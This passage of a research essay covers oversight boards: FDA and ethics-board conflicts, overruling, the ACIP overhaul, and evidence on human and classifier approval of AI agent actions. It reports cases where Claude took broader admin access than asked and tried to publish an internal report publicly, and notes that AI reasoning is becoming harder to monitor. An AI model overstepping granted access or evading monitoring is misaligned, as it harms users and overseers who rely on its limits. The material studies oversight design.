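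From 2020 the Cincinnati stroke board sent some trials to an independent board, partly because a public university can't hire new staff quickly. It also stopped reviewing some routine matters. When Linke and colleagues sampled 10 sites in one trial, 29 of the 48 changes the board had approved were only changes of staff. The hospitals now check most of their own staff, and the board checks only lead researchers and people who declare a financial interest. This seems a sensible way to save time, because the board gave up a large share of its caseload and kept the cases most likely to matter. Raising the threshold for all referrals until the queue disappeared would be riskier, because the number of dangerous cases doesn't fall when a board is busy.

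Regulators may relax the rules in an emergency. HHS allowed an exception to its single-board requirement for COVID-19 research in October 2020, but *ACTIV trials* reports that this came too late for those trials, which had already arranged to comply. A standing exemption avoids that problem. FDA regulations let a doctor use an experimental treatment in an emergency without the board's prior approval, as long as the doctor reports it within five working days. Any later use at the same institution needs review. Because the board reads the report after the patient has been treated, it can only prevent a mistake from being repeated.

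## Who appoints, convenes and can overrule a board

A board that decides well and quickly may still protect nobody if the officials it is supposed to check can choose its members, keep cases from it or ignore its votes. Most of the research on this is about the FDA's committees, and much of it deals with the older worry that members have conflicts of interest.

### Members with ties to industry

Drug companies pay many leading specialists to consult for them or run trials, and the FDA looks for committee members among the same specialists. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns*, examined 221 meetings of 16 drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one voting member disclosed a financial conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, but only 1 percent of members withdrew because of one. Lurie and colleagues found a weak link between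 some kinds of conflict and votes. When they recounted the votes without the conflicted members, support for most drugs fell slightly, but the outcome never changed.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, studied nearly 1,400 committee members who voted between 1997 and 2011 and found that their votes varied with their financial ties to drug companies. Members with no ties voted for the drug about 52 percent of the time. The figure was 63 percent for members whose only ties were to the company applying for approval, and 84 percent for those who sat on that company's advisory board and no other company's. Members with ties to both the applicant and its competitors voted much like members with no ties.

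These differences don't prove that money changed anyone's vote, because a doctor who already likes a company's drug is more likely to agree to advise the company. They also affect results less than their size suggests, because one member seldom decides the outcome. On a committee of eleven, a member's vote is decisive only if the other ten split evenly. If those ten voted by coin toss, they would split evenly about a quarter of the time, so raising the remaining member's chance of voting yes from 52 to 84 percent would change about 8 percent of results (0.25 × 0.32). Real votes are usually more lopsided, which lowers the figure, though several members with such ties could have a much larger effect.

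Even whether members with conflicts vote for approval more or less often depends on how researchers define a conflict. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's own narrow definition, but significantly less likely to under a broader one. One possible reason is that the broader definition includes specialists who work with many companies and know the field well. In the grant experiment at an American medical school, reviewers were hardest on proposals close to their own field. Cooper and Golec also found that members' expertise and other characteristics predicted their votes better than their conflicts did.

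In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Camara and Kyle tried to separate skill from bias. They identified members' financial ties from the members' scientific papers and from reports to the government. Members with ties had published more and won more federal research grants. In the paper's statistical model, these members were both more likely to vote for a drug and better at judging drugs, and removing their ties would change their votes only slightly.

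A board member's higher approval rate can come from skill as well as bias. Suppose half of all drugs are good. An ordinary member who votes for 75 percent of the good drugs and 25 percent of the bad ones votes yes 50 percent of the time. A more skilled member who votes for 90 percent of the good drugs and the same 25 percent of the bad ones votes yes 57.5 percent of the time. Someone who looked only at the votes would think the second member favored industry.

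Congress nevertheless restricted members with conflicts of interest in a 2007 law. Cooper and Golec report that members' average expertise then fell sharply and votes for approval increased, the opposite of what supporters of the law presumably wanted. But the FDA also introduced simultaneous voting in 2007, so the law may not have caused the whole increase in approval votes. The law is a more likely cause of the fall in expertise, since a new way of voting shouldn't change who sits on a committee.

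A narrower rule that excludes people whose only ties are to the applicant seems better supported. It would remove the members who showed the clearest bias in Pham-Kanter's study and keep most of the experts. But no rule about existing ties will catch payments made later. In *Hidden conflicts?*, a *Science* investigation, Piller (2018) followed 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on drugs it then approved. Forty of them later received more than $10,000 from the drugs' makers or their competitors.

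### Paid by the people they review

Ethics boards have a further problem, because the whole board may depend on the people it reviews. Members with a conflicting interest in a study must stay out of the decision. Nobody counts working for the university that wants the grant as such a conflict, and a rule that did would exclude most of the board.

Individual members have commercial ties too. *Financial Relationships between Institutional Review Board Members and Industry* (Campbell et al., 2006) surveyed board members at American academic medical centres and found that 36 percent had had some relationship with industry in the past year. About 15 percent said their board had reviewed a study sponsored by a company they had a relationship with, or by one of its competitors.

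Independent boards face pressure from customers rather than colleagues. They normally charge for a review whatever they decide, so refusing one proposal doesn't directly lose them money, but a company that runs dozens of trials can take them all to another board. GAO got a fake device approved after trying at most three boards, which shows that a lax board can exist in this market but not that paid boards are laxer than university boards. No published study appears to have sent the same proposals to both kinds of board and compared how often they refused.

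The best evidence that payment can bias reviewers, and that this bias can be reduced, comes from outside medicine. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and a second team sometimes checked their readings. They were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut their emissions.

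The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the source of payment alone mattered. Pollution readings are also easier to check than ethical judgements. Still, the same arrangement would be simple to set up for ethics boards. Companies could pay into a common fund, and an outside office could assign each study to a board.

### How often the FDA goes against a vote

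The two main counts of how often the FDA overrules its committees appear to contradict each other. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covered 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, including meetings on medical devices. The FDA's final action differed from the committee's recommendation 22 percent of the time. In three-quarters of these cases, the agency was stricter than the committee.

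Daval and colleagues studied 298 votes by the FDA's 18 committees on human drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's action matched 88 percent of them. Most of the votes were about whether to approve a drug for the first time or for a new use.

| Committee's vote | FDA followed it | FDA did the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| For a first approval | 142 of 147 (97%) | 5 |
| Against a first approval | 40 of 60 (67%) | 20 |
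| For a new use | 33 of 36 (92%) | 3 |
| Against a new use | 18 of 21 (86%) | 3 |

In this sample, the FDA was more lenient than the committee in about three-quarters of their disagreements (23 of 31) and stricter in the other 8.

Different samples are part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues counted devices and other products as well as drugs, and found that disagreement was more common when a meeting was about safety. But the length of follow-up may matter more. The FDA often turns a drug down at first and approves it a few years later, once the company has fixed a problem or run another trial. Daval and colleagues checked each decision a year after the vote and again in November 2022, more than twelve years after the earliest votes. Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, so they could not have followed their cases for as long.

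An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose committees vote for 100 drugs and against 40. The FDA initially rejects 20 of the 100 and approves 5 of the 40. Over the next few years, it approves 16 of those 20 and 7 more of the 40.

| | At the first decision | Some years later |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected after a positive vote | 20 | 4 |
| Approved after a negative vote | 5 | 12 |
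| Share of all votes discordant | 18% | 11% |
| Share of those where the FDA was stricter | 80% | 25% |

Both columns cover the same committees and the same agency. The FDA appears stricter than its advisers when only its first decisions are counted, but less strict when later decisions are included.

The longer follow-up also makes the FDA look more willing to overrule a negative vote than it is. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) describes an earlier paper by Daval's team that identified ten new drugs approved after a negative vote between 2010 and 2021. One was florbetapir, which makes Alzheimer's plaques visible on brain scans. In 2011 the committee voted 13 to 3 against approving it at that point, then 16 to 0 for approving it if the company trained doctors to read the scans consistently. The company developed the training, and the FDA approved the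 product in 2012. The case counts as an approval after a negative vote, even though the FDA followed the committee's advice.

The ten also include olaparib, one of the two cancer drugs on which the FDA asked whether to wait for more results. The committee advised waiting, and the FDA then approved the drug for a different group of patients.

For first approvals, the committees' votes agreed with the FDA's decisions with a kappa of 0.68, well above the roughly 0.33 between two NeurIPS committees judging the same papers. This doesn't show how much the votes influenced the FDA, because its staff write the questions and may have been leaning the same way before the meeting. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to disagree with a divided committee than with a united one. This could be because the FDA took the votes seriously or because committees divided on the hardest cases.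 Disagreement was not associated with members' conflicts of interest, speeches by the public or media coverage.

### Aducanumab

The best-known case of overruling is aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug whose joint briefing document was largely favourable. Its maker, Biogen, had run two nearly identical trials and stopped both in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail. With more data, one trial seemed to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22 percent, while the other showed no benefit.

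In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether it was reasonable, given the other evidence, to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain, and none said yes.

The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 on grounds it had not put to the committee. It used accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug changes something measurable that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency decided this met that standard. Three members of the committee then resigned.

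The FDA was entitled to overrule the committee, and its theory about amyloid has some support. In 2023 another committee voted 6 to 0 that a trial of lecanemab, a similar drug, confirmed a benefit. The stronger objection is that the FDA approved the drug on grounds it hadn't asked its experts to consider. If it had told the members that the grounds might change, they could have given their view, and the public would have learned whether the agency was overruling them on that too.

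The FDA explained its decision, which it seldom does after going against a committee's vote. It published a point-by-point rebuttal of the committee's concerns, which Daval and his colleagues regard as a model for future cases, Craven reports. The rebuttal didn't reverse the approval, but it gave critics specific reasons to dispute. Medicare, the government insurer for older Americans, had its own money at stake and checked the FDA's decision more effectively than the committee had. In April 2022 it limited coverage largely to patients in clinical trials. Few people ever took the drug, and Biogen gave it up in 2024.

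### Not asking

An agency that expects a board to disagree can avoid having to overrule it by not consulting it. The FDA's referrals to committees had fallen to 6 percent of new drugs by 2021. Craven reports that of the 482 new drugs the agency approved from 2010 to 2021, it approved 10 after a negative vote and 368 without consulting a committee.

Most of those 368 were probably not controversial, but people outside the FDA can't easily tell which ones deserved a meeting. The 2007 law required the agency either to refer each wholly new drug to a committee or to state why it had not. According to Craven, the agency's explanations have been broad. Daval's team wants the agency to publish criteria that people could compare with what it does.

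In 2025 the FDA came close to abandoning advisory committee meetings on individual drugs. George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, said in September that they were redundant and took a great deal of work. He seemed to retreat from this in a later interview, and resigned in November. The investment bank Jefferies counted seven meetings that year, all before the autumn, compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024 (reported in BioSpace, *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*). The FDA went against the committee in three of the seven, approving two drugs after negative votes and rejecting one after a positive vote.

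Jefferies put the rate of disagreement in the previous five years at 16 percent. The rise to 43 percent could be chance, because if the underlying rate had stayed at 16 percent, three or more disagreements in seven would happen about 9 percent of the time. The fall in the number of meetings is the more important change.

For some of the meetings that did take place, a hiring freeze kept the FDA from recruiting temporary members who specialised in the diseases under discussion. An agency insider told BioSpace that this was partly why one cancer meeting was in "absolute chaos". That summer the FDA also tried a different format, with two expert panels, one on antidepressants in pregnancy and one on hormone treatment for menopause. Critics found both panels one-sided. A panel whose members all agree with the official who invited them can make that official's view appear to have expert support,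 which is arguably worse than holding no meeting.

Committees, including the one that backed Moderna's flu vaccine, were meeting on individual products again by the summer of 2026. The agency doesn't appear to have adopted the criteria that Daval's team asked for, so in most cases it still decides whether to consult a committee.

On 29 July an FDA panel considered deramiocel, Capricor Therapeutics' cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA had rejected the therapy a year earlier but agreed to look at a revised application. Capricor's trial had met its main goals, but agency scientists were sceptical of the data, and the panel voted 9 to 3 that the results did not amount to substantial evidence (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*).

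The FDA rejected the therapy again in November. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the agency accused the company of "serious data integrity violations", including breaches of the rules that keep a trial blinded and changes to the statistical plan after the fact. Agency scientists had doubted the data before the committee met, so the rejection doesn't show that the committee's vote settled the matter, even though a count of agreements will record it as the FDA following its committee.

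The other July meeting dealt with peptides, small protein-like molecules that wellness influencers promote for healing and weight loss. The FDA had barred specialised pharmacies from making four of them in 2023 because of safety concerns, and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has since advocated for them. The panel narrowly recommended letting pharmacies make all four, although nobody had rigorously tested them for the proposed uses, according to Fidler (2026) in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*. RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides* reports that the vote on two of them was 8 to 6, with one abstention.

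Federal law requires the FDA to consult a committee before it adds an ingredient to the list that these pharmacies may use, unless public health demands faster action. But consulting a committee has limited value if the result depends on who is invited. With a vote of 8 to 6 in favor, replacing two members who voted yes with two who would have voted no would reverse the recommendation.

### Replacing the whole board

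On 9 June 2025 Kennedy removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the panel that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. ACIP has more legal weight than an FDA committee. Once the CDC adopts ACIP's recommendations, they affect what insurers must cover, and since 1993 the committee has decided which vaccines a federal programme provides free to children.

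Kennedy mainly argued that he was putting public trust "above any specific pro- or anti-vaccine agenda" (Becker's Hospital Review, *CDC clears path for 2nd vaccine advisory panel overhaul*) and that the committee had persistent conflicts of interest. The evidence on conflicts doesn't support him. Pham-Kanter, now publishing as Genevieve Kanter, and colleagues found in 2025 that the share of ACIP members reporting a conflict had fallen from about 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. Low trust in vaccine policy was a real problem, but Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for years, and critics thought he wanted a committee that shared his views.

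Health secretaries had always had the power to appoint members, but by custom they filled seats in rotation, from people whom scientific and medical organisations had nominated and officials had vetted. Kennedy's appointees met three times in 2025. They recommended against a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and replaced routine recommendations for COVID-19 vaccines and for hepatitis B vaccination at birth with individual decisions, according to *Judge pauses overhaul of vaccine committee and recommendations*, a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The health department adopted the committee's votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026*.

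In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11, without consulting even the new committee. President Trump had told Kennedy to bring the American schedule closer to those of other rich countries.

Several medical organisations sued, and in March Judge Brian Murphy ruled mostly in their favour. He found that Kennedy had probably broken a law that requires federal advisory committees to be balanced. BioSpace's *Kennedy’s Vaccine Policy Overhaul Stymied by Federal Judge* quotes him as writing that Kennedy had replaced the members "without undertaking any of the rigorous screening" that the government had used for decades. According to NTD's *RFK Jr. Updates Guidelines for CDC Vaccine Advisory Panel*, he thought that, even on a generous reading, only six of the fifteen members at the time had meaningful experience with vaccines. Murphy blocked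 13 appointees from serving and set aside the new committee's votes.

Murphy also blocked the January cuts. He concluded that the CDC had no authority to make them without the committee's input (reported in the managed-care journal AJMC, 2026), because the laws on health insurance and Medicaid refer to ACIP's recommendations by name (Medical Economics, 2026).

The ruling blocked the new members from serving but did not reinstate the old ones, and ACIP has not been able to meet since. In April the government published a notice renewing the committee's charter, the document that allows it to exist. The CDC then withdrew the notice because of a timing error, so the charter lapsed and the agency had to re-establish the committee (CDC, 2026). A further charter in June narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines.

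*CDC vaccine recommendations are at a standstill* (Stobbe, 2026) reports that by September the CDC had made no recommendation on mFlusiva, a newly approved flu vaccine that had done well in older adults. Medical societies have issued their own advice, but they can't add a vaccine to the programme that gives children free vaccines.

The government accepted the rulings on the childhood schedule and the votes, and appealed only against the block on the 13 appointees. At a hearing in October, one of its lawyers argued that the order left the committee unable to work because any new appointments might need the court's approval. The chief appeals judge complained that Murphy had not explained why he was entitled to block the members, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved*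 (IDSA Reporter, 2026) reports that the health department is taking nominations for new members until 31 December 2026.

### Which safeguards held

Nobody has compared safeguards for a board's independence in a controlled study, but these cases show how several of them work under pressure.

ACIP's members served terms of up to four years, but the terms did not protect them because Kennedy could dismiss them at any time. A term protects a member only if removal requires a good reason and someone other than the appointing official can judge whether the reason is good enough. With that protection, staggered terms slow down a takeover. If 17 members serve four-year terms that end at different times, about four seats open each year, and an official needs more than two years to appoint a majority. Replacing a board that really is incompetent or corrupt would take just as long.

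Outside appointment limits what a single official can do only if it is binding. Outside groups had long nominated ACIP's members, and the CDC's April charter papers still described year-round applications and an annual public call for candidates, but Kennedy didn't have to choose from the people who applied. The arrangement is stronger at the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, where the Chief Justice picks members from judges who already have life tenure, and each serves a single term of at most seven years. The government can't appoint or dismiss the judges who review its requests, but the Chief Justice alone chooses the whole court. A board could avoid that weakness by dividing its seats among several appointing bodies.

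Mandatory referral worked best in court. The CDC had to undo its January cuts because the law gave ACIP a part in the decision, whereas no one could have forced the FDA to resume most of its committee meetings if it had stopped holding them. But requiring a board's approval gives officials more reason to take over the board, and it means nothing can be approved when the board can't meet. That is tolerable if doing nothing is safe, as is roughly the case when an ethics board can't review a new study. It was harmful for vaccines, because people needed advice before the next flu season. A rule that members stay in office until lawful successors replace them would have kept ACIP running.

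Requiring officials to publish their reasons for overruling a board is the weakest of these protections, since an official can give reasons and go ahead anyway. It is still worth doing, because it takes little effort and makes it harder to overrule a board quietly. For the FDA, the rule should also cover decisions made on grounds that the committee never discussed. In the case of aducanumab, the FDA would have had to either hold a second meeting or state publicly that it had decided not to.

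Courts can enforce any of these rules, but slowly. Murphy ruled nine months after Kennedy dismissed the old committee. By then the new committee had met three times and the government had acted on its votes. Murphy could set those votes aside because vaccine recommendations are reversible, but this could not help anyone who had already gone without a vaccine and fallen ill.

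## What is known about people and boards approving AI actions

Ethics boards and FDA committees judge plans that people write and carry out. The evidence on approving AI actions is newer, and most of it concerns individuals rather than boards. Much of it comes from software companies, where AI agents now do a large share of the work.

### Permission requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026 it normally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Because most commands are harmless, a careful user would approve nearly all of them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

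Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out how closely people read approval requests. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. An AI classifier that Anthropic had built to do the same job blocked 937, or 89 percent.

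Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier, and the testers had no files of their own at risk. The article also doesn't give the number of safe commands the classifier blocked, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. But even if people working on their own projects caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

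Keeping the human as a second check would have raised the share of harmful commands stopped only from 89.0 percent to 89.6 percent. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so commands that looked harmless to the classifier apparently tended to look harmless to people too.

Testers also got worse as they went on, stopping about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Part of the drop may have another cause, since testers who clicked through quickly would have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

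People seem to pay more attention when asked to approve something larger than a single command. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Many of them probably just want the work done another way, so the figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangers, but it does suggest that they read the plan. An instruction submitted to a board is more like a plan than like one command in a long series. A board that approved long lists of routine instructions in a single vote would lose that closer attention.

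Many users avoided the permission requests. By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written standing rules that let commands run without approval, and almost all of these users had rules broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. These users had every right to waive a check on their own work, but a principal who found a board tiresome would have the same motive to avoid it.

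Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

At Anthropic itself, the classifier caught some dangers that nobody could have found in the instruction. One employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another case, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A board would have had no reason to refuse either request. Approving instructions therefore can't replace checks on what the AI does afterwards.

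Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that a person who signs off on decisions a system has already made provides only "a veneer of human oversight". They accept that human approval can work, but only if the reviewer understands the system, has time to think and is free to say no. They want designers to show that such an arrangement works as intended. Planted requests like Anthropic's are one way to show this.

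### When reviewers can't keep up

Overloaded boards tend to spend less time on each case or pass cases to someone else. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company that did both. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Changes per developer roughly doubled, and by the end of the period the company was labelling about 90 percent of changes as AI-authored.

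Colleagues normally read a proposed change before it goes into the product. The number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The table applies the study's percentages to a starting volume of 100 changes.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | about 65 |
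| A person approved it without comment | 50 | about 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | about 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. AI reviewed many of these, and the share of all changes it reviewed rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

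Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. The missing human reviews might still have caught problems, because a revert happens only when someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. He and colleagues point out that the measure misses defects, incidents and code that has become harder to maintain. They also found no sign that developers were especially likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-authored change. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, though it may have suffered in ways these measures can't detect.

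The flat revert rate also can't show how much human review helped, because AI was writing more of the code while people reviewed less of it and AI reviewers reviewed more. Human review may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, or it may have caught many that AI reviewers then caught instead. To separate these explanations, a company would have to choose at random which changes got a human reviewer, then track defects for about a year.

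Developers can usually undo a bad code change, but a board for important instructions would deal largely with actions that nobody can undo. For those actions, a low rate of later reversals would not be reassuring.

The study is better evidence about what reviewers do under pressure. They kept up by approving more changes without comment. The company's target counted only completed changes, so it did not measure this. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review.

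### AI as the board's staff

An AI could also do the work that human staff now do for boards, such as checking applications and writing summaries. Researchers have started to test language models on ethics applications, but the tests are small and use models well behind today's best.

The highest detection rate is in Grohmann's *EthicAlly* (2025), which tests an advice tool of the same name for social scientists, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Grohmann, who heads an Austrian institution's ethics committee, had another model write 25 fictional proposals, each containing a particular ethical problem. In one, a surgeon planned to interview patients on his own ward, who might not feel free to refuse. EthicAlly found the intended problem in 24 of the 25. The exception was a plan to offer homeless people incentives to take up work, which Grohmann saw as pressure to conform and EthicAlly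 at first rated as harmless. Grohmann concedes that many human reviewers would have agreed with that rating.

With 25 proposals, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 80 to nearly 100 percent. A bigger weakness is that every proposal had a planted problem, so the test doesn't measure how often the tool raises false alarms. A tool that raises a dozen concerns about every proposal will usually include the right one. In earlier tests that Grohmann describes, models sometimes missed crucial issues until the researchers asked a specific question, such as how to design the consent form. This seriously limits their value to a board, which most needs help with problems it hasn't thought to ask about.

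Models may be more useful for routine checks. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* describes a test in which three models answered 32 standard questions about information sheets from six clinical trial applications, using the HRA's standards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate and found more departures from the guidance. Missing information and contradictory documents delay many applications, so even this modest skill could save boards a lot of work.

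Two other small studies were also encouraging. In one, summarised in ADA News' *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI*, three AI platforms examined ten case studies and identified violations and conflicts of interest, though the investigators still wanted people to check the output. In the other, *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj had two ethicists and two models assess the same research proposal, and judged the models already useful as support. Because the study used only one proposal, it can't show how often the models would be useful.

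A model may also give different answers when it reads the same file twice. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, had GPT-4o extract information from Japanese trial documents ten times. With ordinary instructions, it listed from three to eight benefits to participants, sometimes including the protection of personal information, which researchers owe participants anyway, but with detailed instructions it listed the same two every time. A board might approve a file that lists eight benefits but reject one that lists two. The study had only one assessor and did not compare the model with a human board.

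### Agreement among models

Models agree with one another more than people do. *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* reports an experiment in which three models and twelve physicians answered ethical questions that the models had written.

The models agreed with each other 76.8 percent of the time. Physicians agreed with each other 55.9 percent of the time and with the models 57.9 percent. The models may have agreed more often only because they shared the same mistakes.

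*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found the same pattern in reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for two humans and 5.1 percent for a human and an AI. Replacing one human on a panel with an AI therefore keeps nearly all the variety in its criticisms, but a panel of three AIs loses much of it. Three AI reviewers criticised 83 percent of the parts that human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46.3 percent of the humans' specific criticisms. They also raised points that no human had, and 81.8 percent of those were correct.

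People who have worked with AI reviews also tend to see them as an addition to human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed authors and reviewers after a trial at AAAI-26, an AI conference. About 54 percent found the AI reviews useful, but 49 percent thought they had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8 percent said an AI review had changed their view of a paper. This is some evidence that people don't defer heavily to AI reviews, although they don't always notice what has influenced them.

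None of these tests appears to have compared a model's verdicts with those of real ethics boards. The HRA could arrange such a comparison cheaply, because it already has minutes from many boards on the same applications. Researchers could have a model review those applications and check whether it raised the points that most boards raised.

### Checking a file that an AI wrote

Board members can check an AI-written summary against the original documents, but they will struggle to notice what the AI left out of both the summary and its list of sources. The surveillance court's lawyers had the same difficulty with the FBI. With an AI, members might hope to see what it considered and discarded by reading the reasoning that many models write down as they work.

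The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI also expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, though it relies on indirect measures that it calls imperfect.

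A board therefore shouldn't treat a clear and sensible account of the AI's reasoning as proof that a file is complete. It would do better to have people rebuild a random sample of files from the original material and look for omissions. A second AI could check many more files, but it might well miss the same things as the first. The applicant's own use of AI adds to the risk of omissions. *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* reports that ethics boards already receive research plans written partly by AI. If the applicant and the board's staff use the same model, a danger it misses in the plan is likely to be missing from the staff file too.

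### Review bodies at AI companies

AI companies have their own review bodies, which differ widely in what they review and what they can stop. Schuett and two colleagues set out five choices in designing one: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides (and whether its decisions bind the company), and its resources. They suggest that a board could oversee model releases much as an ethics board oversees research, but with a concern for safety in general. It could also rule on whether a project breaks the company's principles.

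The bodies at the leading developers mostly deal with releases, policies or the company's direction. In 2024 OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee, made up of company directors, authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They can elect some of its directors but don't vote on individual decisions. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. According to Schuett and colleagues, an earlier DeepMind committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes.

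Meta's Oversight Board comes closest to ruling on particular cases. It decides whether individual posts should stay on Facebook or Instagram, and Meta has to comply unless that would break the law, though the board's wider policy recommendations are only advice. But most of the posts it reviews come from people rather than AI, and it usually hears a case after Meta has acted. None of these bodies was set up to approve individual instructions before an AI carries them out.

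The Oversight Board publishes reasons for its decisions, so outsiders can dispute them. But outsiders can't calculate an error rate from how often the board overturns Meta's decisions, because the board picks a few difficult or important cases from a very large number of appeals, and there is no agreed right answer to compare its rulings with. Release committees are even harder to assess because they make so few decisions. Schuett and colleagues called the whole subject understudied in 2023. The research they cite consists mainly of case studies and discussions of design, which don't measure how often such bodies decide correctly.

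The boards that collapsed are more informative. Google closed an external advisory council one week after announcing it, because of objections to some of its members. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an AI ethics board for three years. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon's replacement board gives feedback on a limited number of products. Like the FDA with its committees, Axon could avoid an unwelcome answer by not asking its board, and the members' strongest response was to resign publicly.

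Even a board that the company consults could do some harm. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board's work. This would be especially dangerous if the board had time only for a quick check while everyone else assumed it had done a full review.

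## A worked forecast for a board that approves AI instructions

Suppose an organisation runs a corrigible AI system, which carries out whatever its principal orders, and sets up a board of nine experts who can block instructions. The system receives 10,000 instructions a day, 10 of which would do serious harm. A small staff triages the instructions and sends the board those that need its approval. Nobody has run such a board, so most of the figures in this forecast are assumptions.

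### From 10,000 instructions to 3.6 harmful ones

| Input | Value | Assumed or measured |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions a day | 10,000 | Assumed |
| Harmful instructions a day | 10 | Assumed |
| Share referred to the board | 1% | Assumed (two American universities sent about 0.6% and 3% of ethics applications to the full board) |
| Harmful instructions referred | 8 of 10 | Assumed |
| Harmful instructions the board stops | 80% of those it sees | Assumed |
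| Sound instructions the board refuses | 5% of those it sees | Assumed |
| Discussion per case | 40 minutes | Measured, in English ethics committees |

The 80 percent is roughly what a majority of nine would achieve if a fifth of the files misled every member and each member were independently right 87.5 percent of the time on the rest. The number of harmful instructions that the AI carries out each day is then

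10 − (8 × 0.8) = 3.6

Two of these never reach the board, and the board approves the other 1.6. Together they add up to about 1,300 a year. The board also refuses 4.6 of the 92 sound instructions it sees each day.

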